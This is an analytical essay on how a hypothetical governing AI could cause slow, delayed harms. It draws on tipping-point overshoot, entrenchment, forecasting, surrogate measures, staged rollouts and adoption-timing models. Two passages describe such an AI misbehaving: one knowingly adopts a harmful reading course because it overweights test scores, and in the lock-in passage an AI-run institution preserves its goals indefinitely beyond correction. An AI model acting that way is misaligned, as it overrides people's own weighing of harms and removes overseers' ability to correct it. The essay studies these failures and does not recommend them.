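A slow system can briefly cross a tipping point and still return to its old state, as *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) shows. One of the paper's simple models represents the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, with an assumed threshold of 4°C of global warming. The currents collapsed when warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle back to 1.5°C, but they recovered when it exceeded the threshold by 2°C and settled back in 1,150 years.

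For a symmetrical rise and fall, the old state survives if

χ < 16 τ² / t_e²

Here t_e is the time spent past the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance under the conditions it finally returns to. χ is the height of the overshoot as a fraction of the safety margin, which is the distance between those final conditions and the threshold. An overshoot that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as high.

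Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived this relation from the way such systems behave close to a tipping point. In simplified form, the state x follows

x'(t) = k x² + r(t)

where k is a constant and r is how far conditions are past the threshold. While r is negative, x has a stable resting point at −√(−r/k) and a point of no return at +√(−r/k). The two points merge when r reaches zero. Past the threshold nothing holds x in place, but it moves slowly at first because both terms are small, and this leaves time to turn back.

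Suppose r rises to a peak R and falls along a parabola, r = R(1 − 4t²/t_e²). On the borderline between recovery and collapse, x moves along the straight line x = Rt, which fits the equation only if k R t_e² = 4. If conditions end up a distance D below the threshold, small disturbances there die away at the rate 2√(kD), so τ = 1/(2√(kD)). Substituting for k and writing χ for R/D gives the rule above.

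The rule holds for small, slow overshoots. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found that large overshoots are more dangerous than the rule predicts. For some shapes of overshoot, doubling a large peak halves the safe time, whereas the rule predicts a reduction of only 29 per cent.

The lake model shows the same pattern. Suppose the lake is clear with 0.04 added each year, the farmers suddenly add more, and after some years they return to 0.04:

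| Added each year during the overshoot | Excess over the threshold | Longest overshoot from which the lake recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0065 | 41 years |
| 0.10 | 0.0265 | 15 years |
| 0.15 | 0.0765 | 6 years |

Quadrupling the excess should halve the safe time under the original rule, but here it cuts the time from 41 years to 15.

Random disturbances make the boundary even less certain. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber found that such disturbances can tip a system whose average conditions never cross the threshold. The climate results also come from very simple models, with thresholds the researchers chose from earlier estimates. They show that a safe overshoot is possible, but they do not give a reliable deadline for any real ice sheet or ocean current.

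### How delay uses up the safe time

A correction can save the lake only if it takes effect before the safe time runs out. Suppose a governing AI changes farm policy so that 0.10 flows into the lake each year, which puts it past the threshold at once. A correction with a total delay of ten years takes effect with five years to spare, but one with a total delay of 16 years comes a year too late. At 0.15 a year, even a ten-year delay is too long.

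The limit is stricter when conditions keep getting worse until the correction arrives. Suppose they drift past the threshold at a steady speed v for the whole of the total delay, T, and then return at the same speed. The peak is vT and the time past the threshold is 2T, so the rule becomes

v < 4 D τ² / T³

If τ is five years, conditions can safely drift by a tenth of the safety margin each year when the total delay is ten years, but by only an eightieth when it is 20. Doubling the delay therefore cuts the safe rate of drift to an eighth, whereas it would only double ordinary accumulating harm. This last step goes beyond the published work and treats a pointed peak as rounded, so the factor of eight is approximate.

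A governing AI's speed would help in reversing a harm. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues point out that, for climate tipping points, the real point of no return depends partly on how quickly people can reverse the warming. An AI that could withdraw a policy in a day would shorten the time spent past a threshold, but only once somebody had detected the harm.

The time available for a correction depends on the system. In *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) estimate that warm-water coral reefs take about ten years to change state, the Amazon rainforest about 100 and the Greenland ice sheet about 10,000. Social systems probably vary as widely. A run can empty a bank in days, so a correction based on annual statistics would come too late, while a language can decline for generations before its last speakers die.

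The same review notes that no empirical method can show that a system has passed its tipping point until the system starts to change state, so a governing AI might not know that its time to make a correction was already running out. The review also states the law backwards, saying that an overshoot twice as high must last only a quarter as long. Doubling the height actually divides the time limit by about 1.4, so a limit of 100 years would become 71 years, not the 25 in the review's example.

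Slowing down doesn't always help either, though some systems fail because conditions change too fast for them to adapt, even if the final level would be harmless. The review cites a model of the Atlantic currents in which some fast overshoots are more dangerous than slower ones. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, studied a slow system that temporarily pushes a faster one past its threshold. If the fast system responds to the level of the slow one, a slower change keeps it in danger for longer. If it responds to the speed of the change, a slower change pushes it less far and may not push it over the threshold. For example, a town might cope with losing a thousand office jobs over 20 years but not with losing them in one year.

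### How a change becomes entrenched

In the lake model, people can reduce pollution whenever they choose, but entrenchment in a society can make reducing a harm slow or too expensive, so the society stays past the threshold longer.

Lost investment is the easiest harm to price. Suppose a governing AI subsidises a new type of home heating that slightly pollutes indoor air, and each year 100,000 households spend $10,000 on a system that lasts 20 years. If the AI bans the systems after one year, owners lose about $1 billion in remaining equipment value. After ten years, they lose $7.5 billion. The loss levels off at $10 billion after 20 years, because old systems then wear out as fast as households install new ones. If households installed them ten times as fast, the loss would approach $10 billion within the first year.

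The AI could instead stop new sales and let the existing systems wear out. Nobody would have to scrap anything, but some people would breathe the polluted air for another 20 years. This kind of entrenchment ends unless people renew the investment. Contracts can last longer than the equipment, for example when a lender has financed a factory on the promise of 30 years of subsidies, but a government can usually end such contracts by paying compensation.

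Skills are harder to restore because people learn them from others who have them. Suppose a governing AI takes over safety inspection, and each experienced inspector can train one newcomer at a time. With 1,000 inspectors left, a country could double its workforce in one round of training. With ten left, it would need about seven rounds to get back to 1,000, and with none it would have to relearn the craft from books. The Polish doctors whose detection rates fell were still in practice, so they could presumably retrain.

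Closed institutions are also hard to restore. A government can reopen a statistics office by passing a law, but by then the staff will have found other jobs, the survey data will have a gap, and the public will be out of the habit of responding. The closed office might also be the one that would have detected the harm.

A correction can also come too late because the records of what to return to have disappeared. OpenAI had a previous version of its model to go back to, but a society has no complete record of how it used to work. It can keep the text of an old law, but not all the customs and unwritten agreements that made the law work. People also forget what used to be normal, which helped the petrol industry argue that lead in the body was natural.

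AI might narrow the range of alternatives that people consider. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. The paper reports that diversity in real use of OpenAI's GPT models dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since the people using the models, or their reasons for using them, could have changed at the same time.

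AI could also make an entrenched policy easier to reverse. It could redraft thousands of contracts, keep far more detailed records than any ministry does, and teach a skill that few living people practise. But this would depend on whether anyone had asked it to preserve the alternatives before they disappeared, and preserving them costs money while the new policy still looks like a success.

### Could AI make an arrangement permanent?

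All these forms of entrenchment weaken eventually, as equipment wears out and a new generation learns new skills. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could create a form that doesn't weaken. They ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could pursue the same goals indefinitely.

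Finnveden and colleagues start from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Suppose each copy of a statement of goals has a 1 per cent chance of a particular error each year, the errors are independent, and the institution repairs every copy annually by majority vote. With nine copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million years. The institution could use the same method to preserve the AI systems that interpret the goals, so it would never have to hand power to successors with different views. It could also store copies in many places to survive disasters. They conclude that the institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had no rival strong enough to overthrow it. They present this as technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

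Exact copying would preserve an AI's mistakes too. If copies of the AI that introduced the reading course decided by majority vote, its slight bias towards test scores would never drift back towards what people want.

History gives little reason to think that a regime or law can be made permanent. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. The United States wrote the prohibition of alcohol into its constitution, which is very hard to amend, and repealed it within 14 years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, even Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

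The lock-in argument goes far beyond experience. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to be below about seven in ten million. No historical record is long enough to show that any institution has had a risk that low.

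The historical record is also a poor guide if AI removes the causes of past failures, such as rulers dying and leaving heirs who want something else, or soldiers and officials refusing orders. A governing AI would not age, and if it replaced the officials, nobody would be left in the chain of command to refuse. On these two points the argument for lock-in is strong, provided that engineers can make an AI keep its goals reliably. Current alignment methods don't guarantee this.

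Other causes of change would remain. Foreign competitors can conquer or outperform a badly run state, and an AI that governed one country among many would still face them. Stored goals can also become hard to apply as the world changes. A rule about wages is clear while most people have jobs, but an exact copy of it doesn't show how to apply it when few people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult preserved minds about such cases, which would settle disputes consistently but not necessarily well. The case for permanence therefore depends most on the absence of rivals, a political condition more than a technical one.

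So far, companies have replaced AI systems quickly, and even the popular GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT. But these companies make money from new models, and a governing AI might have no owner with a similar motive to replace it.

An arrangement can outlast the people it harms without being permanent. If AI halved the yearly chance of an arrangement ending from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, its average life would double from 100 years to 200. This is a far more modest claim than that AI could lock in an arrangement for a million years. It would require only that AI remove some of the usual causes of change, such as succession disputes and disobedient officials.

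## Could the AI foresee a slow harm before it is measured?

A capable enough AI might predict a slow harm before there is any data on it. The chemists Rowland and Molina warned about CFCs 11 years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer, because they understood the chemistry. A governing AI that understood schools and labour markets equally well could work out that its reading course would lower pupils' later pay, and never introduce it. This is the strongest objection to the worry about late detection. How far it answers that worry depends on how good the AI's forecasts are and what the AI does with them.

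### A controller that acts on a forecast

Engineers have used forecasts to cope with delay since 1957, when Otto Smith proposed the controller now called the Smith predictor. The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* describes it as an ordinary controller that subtracts the expected effects of its recent actions from the measured error.

In the earlier budget example, the AI saw deficit figures that were two years old and kept raising taxes after the budget had balanced. With a Smith predictor, it would estimate today's deficit, z, from the old figure and its own record of tax changes:

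z(t) = x(t − T) − (all the AI has cut from the deficit since time t − T)

If nothing else has moved the deficit, z(t) is exactly the true deficit, x(t). The AI reacts to z with the same gain as before, so the deficit follows

x'(t) = −k x(t)

The equation no longer contains the delay, so the deficit shrinks smoothly at any gain. With k = 0.5, the figures still show $100 billion after one year, but the AI subtracts the $39 billion it has already removed and acts on the remaining $61 billion. After four years the deficit is down to $14 billion, whereas the AI without a predictor had run up a surplus of $50 billion by then. The best players in Sterman's beer game did much the same when they counted the cases they had already ordered.

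Now suppose the AI has the delay wrong and believes it is M years instead of T. It then subtracts the tax changes of the wrong period, and the equation becomes

x'(t) = −k [x(t) + x(t − T) − x(t − M)]

If M equals T, the last two terms cancel and the delay disappears. If M is zero, the AI is not forecasting, and the original equation returns with its swings. For cases in between, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees stability for systems that are stable when left alone. By the same argument applied to the budget, the swings die away if the gain times the error in the delay is less than 1.

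Without a forecast, an AI facing a ten-year delay had to keep its gain below about 0.16 a year. If it knows the delay to within a year, it can safely raise the gain to 1. For a gain of 12, it would need to know the delay to within a month, so a faster controller needs a more accurate model. In one example in *Predictive Control*, a system with a delay of two time units becomes unstable if the real delay is 27 per cent, or about half a unit, longer than assumed. With a delay of eight units, an error of 7 per cent, also about half a unit, is enough.

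Misjudging the strength of a policy matters too. If the AI knows the delay exactly, the budget still settles as long as taxes have less than twice the effect it expects. If the AI overestimates the effect of taxes, it still corrects the deficit, but slowly.

Engineers disagree about how useful the predictor is in practice. *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?* (2019) argues that it performs little better than ordinary industrial controllers once engineers tune both to tolerate the same errors, and that it is much more sensitive to mistakes about the delay. The basic version also fails for problems that grow by themselves, such as a debt when the government borrows to pay the interest. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022) shows that a fuller estimate of the system's state eases this limitation.

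Cao and colleagues were partly interested in how people move smoothly even though visual feedback reaches them 110 to 160 milliseconds late. Many researchers think the brain compensates by predicting the result of each movement. But a person learns to catch a ball over thousands of throws and sees each result right away. A governing AI would have to wait years for the results of a single reading course, so it would have far less chance to correct its model.

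### What the predictor cannot see

A Smith predictor forecasts the effects included in its model. *Predictive Control* shows that if something unexpected happens, the system behaves as if it had no controller until the delay has passed.

Suppose an unnoticed loophole starts to add $10 billion a year to the deficit. If the AI's figures are two years old, its estimate of the deficit leaves out the latest two years of losses and is always $20 billion too low, however strongly the AI reacts. That error is the rate multiplied by the delay, the same calculation that gave the loss from the reading course. Engineers have modified the predictor to infer such a loss from the figures and correct for it, but the first figures to show the loss still arrive two years late.

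A good model can stop the AI from overcorrecting, but it can prevent a diffuse harm only if it includes that harm.

### How well AI predicts the effects of policies

AI already forecasts world events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

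The economist Eva Vivalt ran the best test so far of whether AI can predict what a policy will cause. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, without internet access, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple guess using the average effect in the other papers.

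The models were also fairly well calibrated. They gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. A governing AI with this ability could tell its overseers which of its changes most needed watching.

Even this accuracy, though, is far too low to foresee a diffuse harm. If young people's earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is $1,060 a year, about 85 times the $12.50 a year that the reading course costs each pupil. Some of Vivalt's measured error is noise in the studies, and an AI would probably make smaller errors about outcomes that barely change. But a forecast of "almost no effect" would not stop anyone from introducing the course, and a realistic range around it would include both a small loss and a small gain.

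The studies in Vivalt's sample were also easier to forecast than a slow harm would be. Researchers had already decided which outcomes to measure, whereas a governing AI would have to think of a harmful outcome before it could forecast it. Relatively few of the effects in the sample were harmful. The subjects include help for job seekers, bans on phones in schools and property tax appeals. The study closest to a gradual harm is a three-month experiment on whether AI assistance erodes the expertise of people who draft patents.

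Other tests raise doubts about the size of predicted effects. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, an older model, to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions tracked the real effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did, but were systematically too large. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology puts the overestimate at a factor of about two. The predictions tracked the real effects less closely in a second set of 15 very large studies.

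Forecasts are least reliable for changes without precedent. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that models which predict behaviour from descriptions of experiments can rely on accidental patterns in their data. Under new conditions, the models' predictions were sometimes very wrong and even reversed the true relationship, and standard checks did not reveal the problem beforehand. These were psychological experiments, but a governing AI would face the same difficulty in predicting the effects of a law unlike any before it.

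Forecasts about the distant future also take a long time to check. ForecastBench can score a new system on its first few hundred questions within about ten days, but no one can score a 2026 forecast of 2040 earnings until 2040.

### Would a second forecaster help?

A government could ask independent forecasters to check the AI's predictions. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation r, the typical error of their average is

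√(r + (1 − r)/n)

times that of one forecaster. With three forecasters and unrelated errors, averaging removes 42 per cent of the typical error. With a correlation of 0.77 it removes 8 per cent, and an unlimited number of forecasters could remove only 12 per cent.

The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers. The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because whenever an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This produces a correlation even between forecasters who reason quite differently.

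More direct evidence supports the same conclusion, however. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models, yet excluding it hurt the best team most, because its forecasts differed from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that pooling forecasts of COVID-19 cases improved accuracy by 34 per cent, whereas pooling unbiased forecasts with unrelated errors would have improved it by 97 per cent.

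As AI improves, second opinions from other models may become less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and those from the same developer, were more likely to make the same mistakes. A less accurate forecaster that works from a different theory or different records could therefore be a better check on a governing AI than another leading model. But if nobody has recorded a particular kind of harm, every forecaster that learns from past data will lack examples of it.

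### Early substitutes and the heart-drug trial

The AI could measure something that changes sooner than the harm, instead of relying on a forecast. Doctors often do this, but a trial of heart drugs showed that it can go badly wrong.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and that these can turn into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether they did.

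*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and still had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal rhythm disturbances. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients died on the drug.

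The mistake is easier to see if the effect is split in two:

effect on deaths = effect through extra heartbeats + effect by every other route

A heart monitor can show whether a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats, but not how the drug affects survival in other ways. In the CAST trial, those other effects were harmful and much larger than the effect of suppressing irregular heartbeats. A substitute measure is reliable only if nearly all of a policy's effect on the outcome passes through what it measures, and a new policy may affect the outcome in ways that older ones did not.

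Test scores at age ten were used as a substitute measure for education, and the reading course raised them while doing harm they didn't capture. A yearly test on long texts would have been a better substitute, and might have revealed pupils' weakness with such texts within a year or two, well before it affected anybody's pay. But somebody would have had to suspect the weakness first, and would have needed older records linking such tests to earnings to judge how much it mattered.

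An AI's forecast can serve as a substitute measure. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat simulated human responses this way and ask when they recover the effect on real people. A related Spotify article, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, reports that the method worked on thousands of past experiments from the website Upworthy, but only with certain ways of calibrating the AI against human data. Nobody can verify that the conditions the method requires hold for a new treatment, and they become less plausible the more the treatment differs from earlier ones.

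### Holding some places back

CAST exposed the danger within about two years because it assigned the drugs at random. A governing AI could also assign its policies at random, which would restore the comparison group that disappears when a policy reaches everybody at once.

Suppose the AI chooses 100 of 200 school districts at random to start a new course and makes the other 100 wait ten years. Later, a recession cuts young people's pay by $300 everywhere, and the course cuts its former pupils' pay by another $200. Pay falls by $500 in the first group and $300 in the second, so the course accounts for the $200 difference. Choosing at random matters because districts that volunteer for a new course may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pay.

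A staged rollout does not shorten latency, since pupils in both groups still have to grow up. A very small harm also remains hard to find. Economists would still need about 56 million people in each group to detect the original loss of $12.50 a year.

Forecasting can reduce the number of people needed. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments in which AI predictions account for some of the variation between people. Economists would predict each person's earnings from records made before the course, then compare only the part of earnings that the predictions did not explain. If the predictions explained half of the variance, 28 million people in each group would be enough. Forecast errors would not bias the comparison, because people would still have been assigned to the course at random.

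Comparing districts also misses any harm that affects both groups equally. If half the country's school-leavers struggle with long texts, employers may simplify jobs everywhere, and pay would then fall in the held-back districts too. The subtraction would remove this loss along with the effect of the recession.

Some harms appear only when nearly everyone adopts a policy. In the lake model, a trial of a new fertiliser on a few farms might raise the phosphorus added each year from 0.04 to 0.05, and the water would stay clear. If every farm used it and the amount reached 0.08, the lake would turn murky. The trial would miss this harm even though its measurements were correct. Testing the fertiliser on whole lakes would avoid this problem, but a government can't test national policies this way because a country has only one economy and one political system.

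### Foreseeing a harm and not counting it

So far, the AI has failed to foresee the harm. It could also predict the harm correctly and decide that the benefits outweigh it.

The AI behind the reading course gave test scores slightly more weight than people would on reflection. Suppose it correctly predicts that the course will cost each pupil $500 in lifetime earnings. It values the rise in test scores at $550 per pupil, while people would value it at $450. The AI introduces the course because it calculates a net gain of $50 per pupil, where people would calculate a net loss of $50. A better forecast would only make it more confident in that decision.

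Better forecasting could make this failure more common. An AI choosing among thousands of possible changes would tend to pick those whose benefits it overrates, and accurate forecasts would help it find them. People can fail in the same way. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers had doubted that its method was legal, so the officials who went ahead had a warning.

An honest AI with good forecasts could publish the predicted effects of each change separately, such as test scores at age ten, earnings at thirty and health at fifty, instead of a single overall score. People could then object to the reading course before any child had taken it, which they couldn't do if the AI could report only measurements. But they would have to read thousands of such forecasts, and a loss of $12.50 a year would look trivial in each one, so somebody would need to add up the predicted losses across all the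 changes.

Saved forecasts would also help overseers work out what to fix after a harm came to light. If the AI had not predicted the loss, they would need to repair its model and recheck the decisions that relied on the same part of it. If it had predicted the loss and gone ahead, they would need to correct its values, and any decision in which it had traded test scores against something else could contain the same mistake.

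## Should deployment wait until harms are understood, or go ahead to reveal them?

When nobody can forecast a harm reliably, a government can hold a change back until it knows more, or introduce the change and see what happens. There is a good case for waiting if research can find the harm, especially when the change would be hard to undo, but the government learns nothing by waiting if only use can reveal the harm. Many slow harms can be found only if some people live with the change while everyone else waits years for the results.

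### What waiting is worth

Economists developed the case for waiting in debates about conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide in ten years. Farming would earn $10 million in the first decade. In the second decade, there is a 60 per cent chance that clearing the forest brings a net gain of $50 million, and a 40 per cent chance that it brings a net loss of $40 million because the forest held valuable medicinal plants. Biologists will know which by the end of the first decade. Leaving out discounting, the expected values in millions of dollars are:

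- clear now: 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 24
- wait, then decide without the biologists' results: 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14
- wait, then decide with their results: 0.6 × 50 = 30

The government should clear the forest now unless waiting will bring new information that lets it avoid the loss. That information adds $16 million to the value of waiting, which is more than the $10 million of farm income the government would give up by waiting. If the government could restore the forest at no cost, it would have no reason to wait. It could clear the trees, collect the $10 million, and replant if the news was bad, for an expected value of $40 million.

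Acting now can be the better choice even when it is irreversible. If the first decade of farming were worth $20 million, clearing now would be worth $34 million, more than waiting would be. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if no new information is coming, and that waiting can also do permanent damage, as when governments put off action on climate change. The value of waiting varies widely in practice. The same chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the compensation they wanted for deciding now instead of a year later was more than three quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up.

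In 1984 several economists pointed out that the argument for waiting changes if going ahead is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepted this but thought it uncommon in conservation. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. A few exploratory wells may be enough, which is a reason to drill those wells but not to develop the whole field.

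### Learning as time passes

Economists now have the same disagreement about AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a "disaster" arrives at a random date, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power. Some of those sectors can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

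Society becomes more confident with each year that passes without a disaster. If μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, the belief changes as follows:

μ'(t) = −λ μ(t) (1 − μ(t))

A sector should switch once its gain this year is larger than

μ × λ × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being stuck)

At first, the new technology is hardly better than the old one and the risk is at its highest, so few sectors or none should switch. As the technology improves and disaster seems less likely, sectors should switch in order of vulnerability, starting with those that have the least to lose. Gradual adoption lets society collect some of the benefits while it is still learning and limits how many sectors a disaster can trap.

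Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a one-in-two chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Their formula then gives this path for as long as no disaster occurs:

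| Year | Remaining probability that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted, if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Oddly, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after about the first 22 years. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71 times this year's loss. At 3.8 per cent growth, the multiple is 500, so getting stuck with a harmful technology is far worse if it is the faster-improving one. Delay also sacrifices relatively little in that case, because a single early year accounts for only about a five-hundredth of the technology's total value.

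This result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The result also depends on a growth rate close to the discount rate, and economists disagree about the right discount rate. The argument for gradual adoption is more robust because it also holds when the damage is small.

The weakest assumption is that society learns at the same pace however many sectors use the technology. In the slower-growing case, no sector should adopt for about 18 years, yet the estimated danger falls from 20 to 9 per cent over those years, without anyone having used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. Their defence is reasonable where researchers can study the danger directly. It fails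 for the reading course, because any harm to wages can't appear until pupils have taken the course.

### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from the opposite assumption to Acemoglu and Lensman, whose approach he calls "lab learning". He argues that people can discover many of AI's harms, such as its effects on jobs or education, only by using it.

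The model has two periods. Let x be the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first. If the technology is harmful, the harm comes to light before the second period with probability x. Some adoption is therefore needed to learn anything, and full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful.

Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 3. The chance of harm is 0.3, and payoffs in the second period count for 0.9 as much as those in the first. The expected payoff in the first period is then x × (1 − 0.3 × 3), or 0.1x. The second period can go in three ways:

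- With probability 0.7 the technology is safe. Everyone adopts it and gains 1.
- With probability 0.3(1 − x) it is harmful but nobody has noticed. Everyone adopts it and loses 2.
- With probability 0.3x it is harmful and people know. If they can give it up, they do, and the payoff is 0. If they can't, the first adopters are stuck and lose 2x.

Adding these up gives the total for each case:

reversible: 0.09 + 0.1x + 0.54x

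irreversible: 0.09 + 0.1x + 0.54x(1 − x)

The first total rises until x = 1, so if adoption is reversible, full adoption is best, with an expected payoff of 0.73. The second total is greatest at x = 0.64/1.08, or about 59 per cent. Starting at that share gives an expected payoff of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption at once and 0.09 for holding everyone back until the second period.

The last term in each total is the value of what people learn. When adoption is irreversible, adopters reveal the harm, but only people who have not yet adopted can act on the warning, so the term contains x(1 − x), which is zero if everybody adopts or nobody does.

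A formula in the 2024 draft gives 77 per cent for the irreversible case, but it contains an algebra error, and the payoffs in the same draft give 59 per cent. The published version, Gans (2025), keeps the broad conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

The best first step changes sharply with the chance of harm:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
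|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full adoption | full adoption | full adoption |
| 30% | full adoption | full adoption | 59% |
| 35% | none | full adoption | 46% |
| 40% | none | full adoption | none |
| 50% | none | none | none |

At 35 per cent, the technology does more harm than good on average, so a government that could not learn more about it would reject it. The chance to learn makes it worth trying, even if adoption is irreversible. At 30 per cent, the same chance to learn makes a government more careful when adoption is irreversible. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, found a similar pattern in a model where every adopter keeps producing information for years. In their model, learning tends to raise the best level of adoption when people are doubtful about a technology and to lower it when they are confident.

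The answer depends on whether people can learn about harms without deploying the technology. Suppose that in the irreversible case with a 30 per cent chance of harm, laboratory research could reveal the harm during the first period without anyone using the technology. If the research had more than a 19 per cent chance of exposing a harmful technology, the best initial level of deployment would drop from 59 per cent to zero. Gans therefore shows that the case for caution depends on having some other way to learn, not that caution is wrong in general. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument in Economic Policy, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn during it.

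### When silence is not good news

In Gans's model, when a harmful technology is in full use, the harm always becomes detectable before the next decision. Slow harms often take longer to appear, in which case there is no signal by then, however many people use the technology.

According to the table, a government should fully adopt a reversible technology with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, as an experiment. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second, because by then it will have dropped the technology if it is harmful. The total expected payoff is 0.34. But if the harm can't show up in the first period, and the government takes the absence of visible harm as proof of safety and carries on, its true expected payoff is −0.38. It would not have started if it had known that the absence of visible harm was no evidence of safety. The experiment is worthwhile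 only if a harmful technology in full use has at least a 53 per cent chance of showing its harm in the first period.

Making the first period longer would let the harm appear, but it would also expose more people before anyone reconsidered. For the reading course, the period would have to last more than six years, and under full adoption every pupil in the country would take the course in the meantime. Gans also assumes, in the reversible case, that stopping ends the damage, which isn't true of the reading course. When past damage is permanent, stopping still prevents further harm, but the experiment does more lasting damage the longer the harm takes to appear.

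Detecting a diffuse harm usually requires a comparison group, so Gans's assumption that full use gives the clearest signal usually fails for such harms. The precision of the comparison depends on x(1 − x), where x is the share of the population that has adopted the system. It is highest when half have adopted and falls to zero when everyone has. A trial covering 10 per cent of people already gives 36 per cent of the information that an even split would.

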